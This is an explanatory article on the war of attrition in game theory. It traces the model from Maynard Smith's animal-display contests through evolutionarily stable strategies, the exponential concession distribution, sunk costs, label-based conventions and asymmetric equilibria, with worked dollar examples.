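# The war of attrition in game theory: from animal contests to economics and auctions

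## What is a war of attrition, and what was it meant to explain?

In game theory, a war of attrition is a contest in which each side chooses when to give up, waiting harms both, and the side that waits longer wins the prize. The British biologist John Maynard Smith devised it in the early 1970s to model animals that settle disputes by displaying at one another. Economists have since applied it to firms in shrinking markets, strikes, lawsuits and political deadlock, and auction theorists study the same rules as an unusual kind of auction.

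Maynard Smith explained the game with an example in *Game theory*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 1997. Two people put $10 between them, and each insists on having it until one gives up and the other takes the money. If they lost nothing by insisting, neither would ever stop. The contest ends only because both lose more the longer it lasts.

### The rules

Suppose the prize is worth v to each side, and each unit of time a side spends waiting lowers its payoff by 1. Each side picks a concession time, when it will give up if the other has not already done so. The contest ends at the earlier of the two times, t, and the side that chose it loses. The winner receives v − t and the loser receives −t. If both chose the same time, the usual convention gives each an even chance of the prize, for an average payoff of v/2 − t. A side does no worse by fixing its time in advance, because all it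 learns during the contest is that the other side has not yet conceded, and its plan already allows for that.

Suppose Ann and Ben are competing for a $10 prize, and waiting costs each of them $1 a minute. Ann is willing to wait seven minutes and Ben four. Ben quits after four minutes and loses $4. Ann has also paid $4, but she wins the $10, so she gains $6. She doesn't pay for the other three minutes she was willing to wait. If we treat the time at which each would concede as a bid, both pay the lower bid.

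Some accounts of the game mistakenly say that each player pays his or her own bid. That is the rule of a different game, the first-price all-pay auction, in which Ann would pay $7 and come out only $3 ahead. The difference affects how one should play, because a plan to hold out for an hour costs nothing in a war of attrition if the rival leaves at once, but costs $60 in the first-price all-pay auction whatever the rival does.

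### The puzzle of restrained fighting

Maynard Smith wanted to know why animals of the same species so often settle disputes without hurting each other. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) gives some puzzling examples. Males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but do not attack when an opponent turns away and exposes his flank. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backwards that two males have to kneel, heads between their knees, to fight with them. Since winners gain mates and territory, one might expect natural selection to have produced better weapons and more willingness to use them.

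The accepted explanation at the time was that restraint in fighting was good for the species. Julian Huxley had argued that dangerous weapons are rare because their use would "militate against the survival of the species". *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) quotes this as probably the most common view. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz reasoned in much the same way. But this explanation seems to need group selection, in which restrained populations outlast violent ones. Within a restrained population, an animal that wins by breaking the rules leaves more offspring, so the restraint erodes. Maynard Smith and Price thought group selection was effective only in rather special circumstances, so they looked for a benefit to the individual animal.

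George Price had started the work with a long manuscript on antlers, which Maynard Smith refereed. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* (Grodwohl and Parker, 2023), Maynard Smith then solved the computing problems that had held Price up, added the war of attrition and wrote the joint paper. The paper's main model was a simulation of five ways of fighting, with 60 points for winning, −100 for a serious injury and smaller amounts for scratches and for time saved. In a population of Hawks, which always fight dangerously, a Hawk averaged −19.5 points while a Mouse, which runs from danger, averaged +19.5, so all-out aggression could not last. In a population of Retaliators, which fight by the conventions until their opponent breaks them, Retaliator did at least as well as any other strategy.

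Other researchers soon questioned the numbers behind that result. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, conclude that animals fight dangerously when the prize is large compared with the breeding they could still expect afterwards, and that the threat of retaliation is not the crucial factor.

Two Retaliators who meet never escalate, so something else must decide which of them gets the territory. The simulation assumed that such harmless contests could be settled. The 1974 paper examined that assumption for contests in which serious injury is impossible. The animal prepared to continue longer wins, so the problem is how long to continue. Maynard Smith and Price had already sketched this game in a short passage near the end of their paper. By 1976, when Maynard Smith and Parker published *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, it was called the "war of attrition".

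### Displays and tournaments

Maynard Smith meant the model for what he called displays, which he distinguished from tournaments. In a tournament, such as two male deer locking antlers and pushing, the larger, stronger and healthier animal wins. In a display, the animals do not touch, or if they do, the contact does not decide the contest and they learn little from it about who would win a real fight.

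Both kinds of contest reward the animal that lasts longer, but the costs arise differently. A stag cannot change his size from one contest to the next, and the costs of being large come outside the contest, for instance when he has to escape a predator. A displaying animal, however, can vary how long it persists each time. It spends time and energy during the contest itself, and spends the same amount whether it wins or loses, as the game assumes. Maynard Smith admitted that real contests can blur this distinction, and claimed only that the analysis applies as far as these assumptions about cost hold.

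He measured every payoff in reproductive success. Applying game theory to people requires a single scale for money, injury and death, which is hard to choose. Natural selection provides one for animals, because a territory and an hour of display both change the number of offspring an animal can expect. On this scale, v is the *difference* between winning and losing. If two birds want a territory too small for both, v is the breeding success expected there minus the success expected in the poorer place where the loser will end up. So v is small for a bird that has somewhere almost as good to go, however rich the contested territory is. The costs include the breeding lost by starting late.

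### Equilibrium, stability and chance

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Suppose Ann will hold out for twelve minutes and Ben leaves at once. Ann gets $10 without spending anything, which is the best she can do. Ben gets zero, and no other plan would leave him better off. If he stays a while and then quits, he loses what he has spent, and if he outlasts her, he pays $12 to win $10.

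Animals do not work out each other's plans, so Maynard Smith and Price used a concept suited to inherited behaviour. An *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS, is a strategy that, once common in a population, cannot be displaced by a rare alternative. Write E(X, Y) for the expected payoff of strategy X against strategy Y. Then S is an ESS if it meets one of two conditions against every alternative T:

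- S earns more than T does when the opponent plays S, that is, E(S, S) > E(T, S); or
- the two earn the same against S, so that E(S, S) = E(T, S), but S earns more than T does when the opponent plays T, that is, E(S, T) > E(T, T).

While T is rare, almost every opponent plays S, so a strategy's success depends mostly on how it does against S. If T does as well against S as S does, then S must do better than T in the occasional contests against T to keep T from spreading.

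No fixed concession time passes this test. If every animal holds out for exactly four minutes over a prize worth 10, each wins half the time and gets 5 − 4 = 1 on average, while a mutant ready to wait five minutes gets 10 − 4 = 6. If they all hold out for twelve minutes, each averages 5 − 12 = −7, and a mutant that leaves at once does better by getting 0.

A *mixed strategy* chooses an action at random with fixed probabilities. Maynard Smith and Parker illustrate it with the game now known as Hawk–Dove. Suppose winning the prize adds 2 to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts 4. Two hawks average −1 each, since each is equally likely to win the prize or be injured. A hawk that meets a dove gets 2 and the dove gets nothing. Two doves average 1 each. Against an opponent that plays hawk half the time, hawk and dove both average ½, so every strategy does equally well against the mixture.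 The mixture is still stable under the equality condition, because it does better against hawks and doves than they do against their own kind. It averages −½ against hawks, where hawks get −1, and 1½ against doves, where doves get 1. A population can produce this mixture if each animal varies its behaviour, or if half the animals are born hawks and half doves.

In a war of attrition, both animals' losses grow until one leaves, whereas in Hawk–Dove one animal suffers a sudden injury. The stable strategy in a war of attrition is a mixture of concession times, with short ones more common than long ones.

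To describe behaviour over time we also need the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that something happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If G(t) is the probability that a contestant has conceded by time t, and g(t) is its density, the hazard rate is g(t) / (1 − G(t)). Suppose 20 of 100 contests are still running after five minutes, and two of those end during the sixth. Only 2 per cent of all the contests end in that minute, but the hazard rate is about 10 per cent per minute, because two of the 20 remaining contests end.

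### Why money already spent should not count

Imagine that Ann has somehow spent $20 in pursuit of the $10. Should she stay for another round? Morgan (2005), in *Supplemental Notes on Wars of Attrition*, works through this decision for two firms fighting to become a monopoly. Let L be what a side has already spent, and let p be the chance that the rival concedes in the coming round. If the rival does not concede, the round costs 1. Quitting now leaves −L. Staying for one more round gives

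p(v − L) + (1 − p)(−L − 1) = −L + pv − (1 − p).

The term −L appears in both options, so it cancels. Staying is worthwhile when pv is greater than 1 − p, or equivalently when p is greater than 1/(1 + v). With a prize of $10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If Ann puts the chance that Ben concedes at 15 per cent, staying one more round gains her $0.65 on average, whether she has already spent $2 or $20.

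The sunk cost fallacy is treating past spending as a reason to carry on. Biologists call it the Concorde fallacy, after the airliner. Coleman and Gross (1991) recount that the British government seemed to base further spending on the Concorde on how much it had already invested, not on the likely return. Some researchers have seen the same error in digger wasps. When two females fight over a joint investment, the one that has invested less is more likely to give up. Fagerström (1982) discusses this pattern in *Maternal Investment, Female Rivalry, and a Fallacy*. The wasps' behavior may not be an error, however. In an exchange with Coleman and Gross (1992), critics recalled Richard Dawkins's suggestion that the wasps could be doing the best their constraints allow.

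Past spending can also matter indirectly, by changing the costs or prospects of continuing. An exhausted animal may face a higher cost for the next minute, and a rival that has already stayed for an hour may have shown how much it values the prize. L cancels in Morgan's calculation because v, p and the cost of a round do not depend on it.

The same logic explains how two sensible players can end up spending more than the prize is worth. Since both of them pay, their joint spending passes $10 after only five minutes. If Ben gives up at minute twelve, Ann wins the prize but finishes $2 down. At minute eleven, though, her $11 is gone whatever she does next, and she can still win the $10. People enter such a contest because the other side may leave early, and they would stay out if they knew it would last twelve minutes.

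A classroom version by Bonatti, from the MIT course *Game Theory for Strategic Advantage*, illustrates how likely a long fight can be. Two teams compete for a presentation slot worth $10, and each pays $5 for every round in which both fight. If the game has at most two rounds and both teams randomise in equilibrium, each fights with probability 10/(10 + 5) = 2/3 in any round it reaches. The probability that both fight through both rounds, so that each pays $10 and neither gets the slot, is (2/3)⁴, or about one in five. Pride or concern for reputation can also prolong such fights, but Open Yale Courses' *Subgame perfect equilibrium* (2008) points out that we should expect long, costly ones even among rational players with ordinary goals, alongside equilibria in which one side leaves at once.

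The players would do better to toss a coin, as Maynard Smith remarked of his $10 example, and get $5 each on average. He made a similar point about animals in 1974. A group would do best if its members displayed only for a very short random period, but individual selection does not make that behaviour stable. The game therefore explains harmless contests without appealing to the good of the species, but the contests it predicts are still wasteful.

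### Real wars, and races to move first

The basic game differs from a military war of attrition, in which armies wear down each other's men and supplies and choose how hard to fight. In the game, neither side can damage the other, and each decides only when to leave. Agastya and McAfee's *Continuing Wars of Attrition* presents a model closer to the military sense: two sides dispute a territory, each chooses its effort at every moment, and a side close to losing becomes less likely to win battles. The waiting game can still capture how long a government will tolerate the burden of fighting a real war. *Continuing Wars of Attrition* gives the examples of the United States in Vietnam and France in Algeria, powers with large budgets for which a long war was politically damaging.

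In a preemption game, unlike a war of attrition, the player who moves first has the advantage, so each hurries to move before the other. Steg and Thijssen (2015), in *Quick or Persistent?*, show how close the two situations can be with an example of two coffee shops that run similar franchises in one town and compete away their profits. If one switches to a different franchise, both escape the competition, but only the one that switches bears the expense. Each would therefore prefer that the other switch, which can lead to a war of attrition. But if the new franchise is more profitable than the old one, though not enough to support both shops, each may rush to switch first, even before switching would otherwise make sense.

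In a war of attrition, waiting must also hurt the players. Stańczak and Struski (2026), in *A Reverse War of Attrition*, study retailers that still hold cheap stock after replacement costs have risen. As in a war of attrition, each may gain if the other raises its price first. But both earn a profit while they wait, and the last to raise its price risks running out of stock and disappointing its customers.

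## How long should a contestant hold out when both sides are alike?

Suppose two animals want the same territory, which is worth v to each of them. Each minute of display reduces each animal's payoff by 1, and nothing about the contest, such as who arrived first, marks one of them out to give way. Since the animals have no distinct roles, we look for a single strategy that every animal in the population can use. No fixed waiting time works. If v is 10, for example, waiting exactly four minutes fails, and so does waiting exactly twelve.

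### Why no fixed time is stable

If all animals wait m minutes for a prize worth v, they get v/2 − m on average, while a mutant prepared to wait slightly longer gets v − m. The mutant's advantage is v/2, however large m is. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, points out that this holds even when the loss from waiting exceeds the value of the prize. If all animals wait fifteen minutes for a prize worth 10, they lose 10 on average, while a mutant prepared to wait sixteen minutes loses only 5.

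If every animal waits for a time m and the prize is worth v, the average animal makes a loss once m is greater than v/2. Leaving early is then better, so an animal should not be ready to wait for ever. A mutant that leaves at an earlier time n always loses the contest and gets −n, which beats the population's average of v/2 − m if n is less than m − v/2. For example, if the prize is worth 10 and everyone waits twelve minutes, any mutant that leaves before minute seven can spread.

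Leaving at once is not stable either. If all the animals do so, each gets half the prize, v/2, on average, but a mutant that waits a moment longer gets all of v. If mutants arrive one at a time in a uniform population, waits can therefore lengthen, collapse and lengthen again. *Evolutionary dynamics of biological auctions* (Chatterjee, Reiter and Nowak, 2012) studies this kind of competition using pairwise invasion plots, which show whether one strategy can spread in a population that plays another.

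### Finding the mixture

An animal playing the stable strategy must therefore choose its waiting time at random. Each waiting time it might choose must do equally well on average against a rival playing the same strategy, because otherwise the animal could gain by choosing the better times more often. Biologists call this result the Bishop–Cannings theorem.

As before, let G(t) be the probability that the rival has conceded by time t, and g(t) its density. An animal that plans to wait until m expects

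E(m) = ∫₀ᵐ (v − t) g(t) dt − m[1 − G(m)].

The first term covers rivals that concede before m, and the second covers rivals that outlast it.

Now compare this plan with one that lasts a tiny moment δ longer. The two differ only if the rival is still there at m, which has probability 1 − G(m). The longer plan then costs δ more, so on average the extra cost is δ[1 − G(m)]. The probability that the rival concedes during the extra moment is δg(m), and if it does, the animal wins v. The two plans are equally good when

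v g(m) = 1 − G(m), or equivalently g(m) / [1 − G(m)] = 1/v.

The left side of the second equation is the hazard rate, so the rival must concede at a constant rate of 1/v. Each further minute costs 1, which is exactly offset by a 1/v chance per minute of winning v. Morgan's rule for a contest in rounds gives the same rate as the rounds become very short. If a round costs δ instead of 1, the chance of concession that makes staying worthwhile is δ/(v + δ), which approaches a rate of 1/v as δ shrinks.

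Only one distribution that starts from G(0) = 0 has this constant hazard rate:

G(t) = 1 − exp(−t/v), with density g(t) = (1/v) exp(−t/v).

This is the negative exponential distribution that Maynard Smith found in 1974. Short waits are the most common, and there is no longest wait.

The derivation assumes that waiting times are spread smoothly, with no clumps or gaps. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, prove that they must be. If the rival had a 20 per cent chance of leaving at exactly minute four, no animal would plan to leave just before then, since waiting a moment longer would give it a good chance of the prize. And if the rival never left between minutes four and six, an animal that planned to leave at minute six would wait two extra minutes without improving its chances.

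### A $10 contest

If Ann and Ben, who each pay $1 a minute to compete for $10, both use this mixture, each leaves at a rate of 0.1 per minute. Someone still waiting therefore has about a 9.5 per cent chance of leaving within the next minute, both at the start and after twenty minutes. Ann's planned wait averages ten minutes, but the median is only 6.9 minutes because a few very long plans raise the average. The probability that she is prepared to wait more than five minutes is 61 per cent, falling to 37 per cent for ten minutes and 14 per cent for twenty.

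The contest ends as soon as either player leaves, so it ends at twice the rate at which each player leaves, 0.2 per minute, and lasts five minutes on average. Each player wins $10 half the time, which is worth $5, and pays $5 on average, so the expected gain is 5 − 5 = 0. Winners come out $5 ahead on average and losers $5 behind, because the average length of the contest is the same whoever wins.

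Individual contests can go much worse than this. Thirty-seven per cent last longer than five minutes, so Ann and Ben together spend more than the prize is worth. Fourteen per cent last longer than ten minutes, and in those even the winner loses money.

The length of a contest is also a misleading guide to how long people were prepared to wait. It shows only the loser's waiting time, as Norman, Taylor and Robertson note in *Stable Equilibrium Strategies and Penalty Functions in a Game of Attrition* (1977), and the winner would have stayed longer. In this example, losers had planned to wait five minutes on average and winners fifteen. Someone who estimated the average plan from the average length of many contests would get five minutes, half the true figure of ten.

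### Why the mixture is stable

Every waiting time earns zero against the mixture, so a mutant playing any other strategy does as well against the mixture as the mixture does against itself. Because the two tie on the first condition for an ESS, the mixture must also do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself.

Take a mutant that always waits exactly m. The mixture outlasts it with probability exp(−m/v) and then gets v − m. Otherwise it leaves first, at some time t, and loses t. On average it gets

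(v − m) exp(−m/v) − ∫₀ᵐ t g(t) dt = 2v exp(−m/v) − v.

Two of the mutants facing each other average v/2 − m. Subtracting this from the mixture's payoff gives the mixture's advantage:

2v exp(−m/v) − 3v/2 + m.

The slope of this expression is 1 − 2 exp(−m/v), which is negative for small m, positive for large m, and zero at m = v ln 2, the median wait. The advantage is smallest there, at v(ln 2 − ½), or about 0.193v. It is therefore positive for every m. For a prize worth 10, the payoffs are:

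| Mutant's fixed wait (minutes) | Mutant against its own kind | Mixture against mutant | Mixture's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 3.41 | 2.41 |
| 6.93 | −1.93 | 0.00 | 1.93 |
| 12 | −7.00 | −3.98 | 3.02 |

The mixture does well against a mutant with a short wait because it usually outlasts the mutant. It usually loses to a mutant that waits twelve minutes, but it often leaves early, whereas two such mutants always wait the full twelve minutes when they meet.

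Maynard Smith's proof compares the mixture only with fixed times, and a mutant might use a different mixture. Geritz deals with this by adding up both sides' payoffs. Together they always receive v minus twice the length of the contest, so we only need to know how long contests last. If two strategies have concession probabilities A(t) and B(t), the expected length of a contest between them is the integral of [1 − A(t)][1 − B(t)] over all times. Now let H(t) be the mutant's distribution. Since the mutant and the mixture do equally well against the mixture, the terms combine to give the mixture's advantage as

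∫₀^∞ [G(t) − H(t)]² dt.

A square is never negative, so this is positive unless the two distributions are the same, and no mutant mixture can displace the exponential one. The same formula shows that there is no other ESS, because in a population that used H, an animal that used G would do better than everyone else. There can still be equilibria in which the two sides behave differently, such as Ann waiting twelve minutes and Ben leaving at once, but the contestants need some way to tell who plays which part.

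### Why contestants should hide their plans

An animal that has waited six minutes is no more likely to leave in the next minute than one that has just started, so its opponent learns nothing from how long it has waited. Maynard Smith asked whether an animal might gain by revealing its intentions in some other way, for instance by displaying more intensely when it means to stay longer.

If animals could bluff, they would all signal that they will stay for ever, and the signals would mean nothing. Suppose instead that signals are honest and binding. An opponent can then outwait the signaller whenever the signalled wait would cost less than the prize, and otherwise ignore the signal and use the exponential mixture. With a prize worth 10, an animal that signals four minutes always loses to this opponent, at a cost of 4.

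An animal that signals it will stay fifteen minutes averages zero against opponents that follow the rule, as any waiting time does against the mixture, because they don't leave at once even though leaving would save them trouble. When two such signallers meet, each averages 5 − 15 = −10. An opponent that follows the rule averages about −5.5 against a signaller, so it does better than a second signaller would. Maynard Smith concluded that selection would oppose any tendency to reveal how long a display will last, and that animals should display at constant intensity until they leave.

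### Why fight for an expected gain of zero?

If the expected gain is zero, an animal could refuse every contest and do just as well. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) call this feature of the equilibrium "rather unsatisfactory", and note that it disappears if contestants value the prize differently and each knows only its own value. Even in the basic game, refusing contests does as well as fighting only while most other animals fight. If they all refused, an animal willing to wait briefly would win every prize.

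Maynard Smith considered a more serious objection. Suppose the animals are fighting over food, and all they lose by displaying is the energy they burn. If the average gain is zero, they seem to burn as much energy as the food contains, and a population that did this would starve.

He answered that v is the difference between winning and losing, which is only the energy the loser needs to find another item. Suppose an item contains 100 units of energy, and finding another like it takes 10. Then v is 10, not 100. Each animal spends an average of 5 units on the contest, and half the time it must spend another 10 searching again, so on average it ends up with 100 − 5 − 5 = 90. An animal that leaves at once and searches elsewhere also ends up with 90. The contest uses up the benefit of getting this particular item, but most of the energy in the food remains.

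Likewise, in a fight over rank, an average gain of zero means a contestant does as well as if it had accepted the lower position.

For the same reason, a more valuable prize does not make the contestants better off. If v doubles while the loser's alternative stays the same, animals on average wait twice as long and lose twice as much by waiting, so their average gain is still zero.

### Other costs, changing prizes and time limits

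So far each minute has cost the same. Norman and colleagues allow the cost of waiting until time t to be any smooth function q(t) that starts at zero, never falls and eventually grows without limit. They imagine an animal choosing how much cost to accept, not how long to wait. Maynard Smith's argument then applies unchanged, and the acceptable cost has an exponential distribution with mean v. Translating costs back into times gives the density

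g(t) = (1/v) q′(t) exp(−q(t)/v),

where q′(t) is the cost of waiting a little longer at time t. The hazard rate is q′(t)/v, so animals leave faster when waiting becomes more expensive. Their average spending does not change, and neither does the average gain of zero.

The shape of the distribution can change a great deal, though. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and waiting t minutes costs t²/10, so the first minute costs 0.1 and the tenth costs 1.9. Few animals leave at the start, when an extra minute costs little, and the most common planned wait is about seven minutes. Norman and colleagues also give an example in which the cost per minute first falls and then rises. The distribution then has two peaks, so contests tend to be either very short or fairly long.

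They also show that the calculation works in reverse. For any continuous distribution of waiting times, there is a cost function that makes it the stable one: q(t) = −v ln[1 − G(t)]. This makes the theory harder to test. If costs rise steadily, we should expect waiting times to follow an exponential distribution, but a different distribution does not refute the model unless we know how costs actually rise. Knowing whether animals' waiting times are exponential therefore tells us little without measurements of cost.

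The value of the prize may also change during the contest. Hendricks and colleagues credit Bishop and Cannings's 1978 paper, *A Generalized War of Attrition*, with the only earlier general analysis of the game in continuous time with complete information. Bishop and Cannings studied a general symmetric game and looked for symmetric equilibria that are also stable. In the form that Hendricks and colleagues use, the hazard rate at each moment is

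(rate at which the payoff from conceding falls) / (extra payoff if the other side concedes instead).

With a constant prize worth v and a cost of 1 per minute, the hazard rate is 1/v. If the prize is food that is worth 10 at first and loses half a unit of value each minute, the hazard rate is 0.1 at the start and 0.2 after ten minutes, when the food is worth 5. Animals become more likely to give up in any given minute as the prize shrinks, even though the cost per minute stays the same.

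A time limit changes behaviour more abruptly. Suppose a contest over a constant prize worth 10 must stop after twelve minutes, and if both animals are still there, each has an even chance of winning. Nobody should plan to leave between minutes seven and twelve, because staying to the end from any point in that period costs less than 5 and brings at least an even chance of winning 10. During the first seven minutes animals leave at the usual rate, and roughly half remain and wait for the limit. Both contestants reach it in about a quarter of contests.

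Imhof (2005), in *The Long-Run Behavior of the Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*, proves a version of this for contests with a finite list of possible waiting times, as a counterpart to a theorem in Bishop and Cannings's paper. When the prize is constant, a contestant playing the stable strategy always has some chance of waiting until the limit, but never leaves before the limit once the cost is within v/2 of the cost of reaching it. If v is at least twice the cost of reaching the limit, everyone waits until then. With a limit of three minutes and a prize worth 10, for example, each animal averages 5 − 3 = 2. A short enough limit therefore gives the contestants a positive average gain, but with a limit of twelve minutes they average zero.

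### When each animal has only one waiting time

As with hawks and doves, a population could produce the stable mixture even if each animal inherited a single waiting time, as long as those times occurred in the right proportions. This leaves open whether natural selection would bring about those proportions or the population would keep changing.

In an appendix to Maynard Smith's 1974 paper, J. Haigh showed that a game with three pure strategies may have no ESS, pure or mixed. In a computer simulation of one such game, the population cycled without settling.

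Imhof models a war of attrition with a finite list of waiting times. Each type of animal has one fixed waiting time, and its numbers grow according to its average payoff, with random shocks added. The game has exactly one ESS, and if the shocks are small, the mix of types stays close to it on average over a long period. With high probability, the type that waits longest never dies out for good.

The basic reason, according to *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, a review of evolutionary models, is that when one waiting time becomes more common, every animal competes against it more often, and the animals that use it suffer most. In the $10 contest, two animals that each wait four minutes average $1 when they meet, while the exponential mixture averages $3.41 against them. So if four-minute animals become too common, their share falls again. This check is missing when uniform populations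 are repeatedly invaded, because the other waiting times are not already present to compete.

This stability can fail if the cost of time depends on what the rest of the population is doing. Cannings and Whittaker (1995), in *The Finite Horizon War of Attrition*, consider animals that play a series of contests within a fixed total time, so a long contest leaves less time for the rest. Eriksson, Lindgren and Lundh, in *War of attrition with implicit time cost*, include no explicit cost for waiting, so the cost of time arises only from the strategies used across the population. They find that when the ratio between the scores in the game is low, the population settles at a stationary mixture of waiting times. When the ratio is high, that mixture is unstable and the population ends up in a repeating cycle.

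## Who gives way when the two sides differ and both know it?

Two animals of equal strength may still differ in a way both can see, such as which one reached the territory first. Maynard Smith showed in 1974 that such a difference can settle the contest at no cost, even if it affects neither the value of the territory nor the cost of waiting.

### Settling a contest by a label

Suppose that in every contest one animal has label A, which might mean "arrived first", and the other has label B. Each animal has each label half the time. Under one rule, A is prepared to wait for a time M greater than v, and B leaves at once. When two animals that follow this rule meet, A takes the prize and neither has to wait. Each animal averages v/2 per contest, as it would if they tossed a coin for the prize.

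Suppose the prize is worth 10, each minute of waiting subtracts 1, and M is twelve minutes. A mutant that ignores the labels wins 10 without waiting when it is A. When it is B, its rival will stay for twelve minutes. If the mutant gives up after four minutes, it loses 4 and averages (10 − 4)/2 = 3 over the two roles. If it outlasts the rival, it loses 12 to win 10 and averages (10 − 2)/2 = 4. Animals that follow the rule average 5, so the rule is stable. It would fail if M were only eight minutes, because a mutant could then outlast A and still come out ahead.

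The label rule can displace the exponential mixture, which was the only stable strategy when the animals had no labels. Both strategies average zero against the mixture, but against the label rule the mixture averages only v exp(−M/v), about 3 in this example, while the label rule averages 5.

The opposite rule, under which B stays and A leaves, is stable for the same reasons, but the two rules cannot coexist. When an animal that stays as A meets one that stays as B, half the time they both wait twelve minutes and half the time they both leave at once. Each animal's average payoff is (−7 + 5)/2 = −1, so the rarer rule dies out and the population keeps the one that became common first.

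Maynard Smith offered two possible examples. Young jumping spiders defend the space around them, wherever they are. When two of them meet, the first to see the other turns and advances, and its rival retreats without a contest. Hans Kummer found a similar pattern in experiments with hamadryas baboons. He put a male and a female that had never met into an enclosure for fifteen minutes while a second male watched. When he let the second male in, it avoided conflict and left the female with the first. Kummer later repeated the experiment with a different female and the two males in opposite roles. Again, the male that had met the female first kept her, so a difference in strength cannot explain both results.

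The baboons could injure each other, so their contest is not a pure war of attrition, but Maynard Smith argued that the same logic applies if both risk injury. Maynard Smith and Parker admitted that they could give no certain example of a label that has no effect on the stakes, and that the first male might have slightly more to lose because of the effort he had put into the bond. They studied the pure case to show that contests can end by convention even when any difference in stakes or strength is too small to explain the result.

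They also described a case in which both contestants have reason to think they are A. Male swallowtail butterflies in California occupy hilltops, and an intruder normally retreats when the occupier challenges it. The researcher Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks, keeping each in darkness on the other days. When he released both there on the same day, they fought a long and damaging contest.

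### When one side wants the prize more

Suppose now the prize is worth $10 to Ann but only $5 to Ben, and both know this. Each still pays $1 a minute. We might expect Ben to leave at once, and this is an equilibrium if Ann is prepared to wait more than five minutes. But Ann leaving at once is also an equilibrium, if Ben is prepared to wait more than ten.

There is also an equilibrium in which both choose their concession times at random. As before, an extra minute of waiting must bring each of them $1 on average. Ben's prize is worth $5, so Ann must concede at a rate of 1/5 per minute. Ann's prize is worth $10, so Ben must concede at a rate of only 1/10. Ben therefore stays longer on average, and Ann wins with probability

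(1/10) / (1/10 + 1/5) = 1/3.

Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, uses the same pair of values and finds the result strange. The contest lasts three and a third minutes on average. Ann wins $10 a third of the time and Ben wins $5 two-thirds of the time, so each expects to win $3.33 and spend $3.33. If Ben left at once, Ann would be $10 better off and Ben would be no worse off.

The result is perverse because each player must concede at a rate that keeps the other indifferent between conceding and waiting. Ann's own valuation therefore does not affect how fast she concedes. If her prize rose to $20, she would still concede at 1/5 per minute, but Ben would concede at 1/20, and her chance of winning would fall to one in five. If her cost per minute doubled along with her prize, neither player's rate would change, because only the ratio of value to cost matters.

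The equilibrium is consistent, since neither player can do better given what the other does. But the only reason it gives for Ben, who has less to gain, to be more persistent is that Ann would otherwise not be willing to randomise. It also implausibly predicts that the side with more at stake will lose more often. Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson (1989), in *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, argued for a different equilibrium, in which the weaker player concedes immediately. They derived this result by allowing for a small chance that a player follows a fixed "irrational" strategy, such as never conceding. According to Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson found it troubling that the stronger player should leave faster.

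Biologists have another reason to reject the mixed equilibrium. Suppose each animal sometimes has Ann's stakes and sometimes Ben's, and the population plays the mixture. A mutant waits twelve minutes when it has more to gain and leaves at once otherwise. It earns zero against the mixture, the same as the mixture earns against itself. But two mutants average 5 when they meet, while the mixture averages about 2.3 against a mutant. The mixture therefore fails the second condition for an ESS.

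### The full set of equilibria

*The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* sets out all the Nash equilibrium outcomes for two players, who may differ in any respect. It assumes that the payoff from conceding falls as time passes and that, at any time before the end, each player prefers the other's concession both to conceding and to a tie. The payoffs if nobody ever concedes can take any value.

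In the simplest equilibria, either one side concedes at once or both wait until the end. Both will wait only if the deadline is short enough to make waiting worthwhile, as was also true when the two sides were alike. If the limit is two minutes and each side has an even chance of winning when both remain, Ann gains $3 on average by waiting and Ben gains $0.50.

The remaining equilibria are mixed, and where they exist, they form a continuum. The indifference conditions determine how fast each side concedes after the start, but not what happens at time zero, when one side may concede with any probability below one. The table shows some examples for Ann and Ben when there is no deadline and, for comparison, the two cases where one side is certain to concede.

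| Who concedes at time zero | Chance that Ann wins | Average length (minutes) | Ann's average gain | Ben's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, for certain | 100% | 0 | $10 | $0 |
| Ben, with probability 40% | 60% | 2.0 | $4 | $0 |
| Neither | 33% | 3.3 | $0 | $0 |
| Ann, with probability 40% | 20% | 2.0 | $0 | $2 |
| Ann, for certain | 0% | 0 | $0 | $5 |

So the higher-value side loses more often in some mixed equilibria, but not all. Ann wins more than half the time if Ben's chance of conceding at the start is greater than a quarter. But the indifference conditions don't determine that chance, or even which of the two might concede at the start.

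Ann and Ben cannot both have a positive chance of conceding at time zero. If Ben might leave at the very start, Ann never plans to leave then, because waiting an instant costs almost nothing and may win her $10. As in the symmetric contest, neither side can have a positive chance of conceding at any single later moment.

The players also cannot fight for a while if both know when one of them is certain to leave. Suppose Ann's money runs out after twenty minutes and Ben knows it. After minute fifteen, Ben can win $5 by waiting at a cost of less than $5, so he will not leave. Ann therefore cannot win after minute fifteen and should leave by then. That gives Ben a reason to stay from minute ten, and the same reasoning repeats in five-minute steps back to the start, where Ann leaves.

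### Deadlines and credible threats

If Ann leaves at once because Ben is prepared to wait for ever, she never finds out whether he would. An equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if each player's plan remains the best choice at every moment the game could reach, including those nobody expects it to reach. This rules out equilibria that rest on threats a player would not carry out.

Subgame perfection does not rule out Ben's threat, even though waiting for ever would cost him far more than $5. If Ann is unexpectedly still there at minute three, Ben only has to decide whether to wait a moment longer, and he should if he expects her to leave in that moment. Alternatively, the two could start randomising at that point, which would give Ann an average payoff of zero from then on and so no reason to have stayed. Hendricks and colleagues therefore find that, without a deadline, immediate concession by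 either side can be subgame perfect.

Nalebuff and Riley (1985) argue instead, in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, that when each side's valuation is private, the aggressive side no longer wants to carry out such a threat if the passive side does fight. The disagreement is over what Ben should conclude when Ann stays. His threat is credible if he thinks she stayed by mistake and will leave in a moment, but it may not be if he thinks she intends to fight on.

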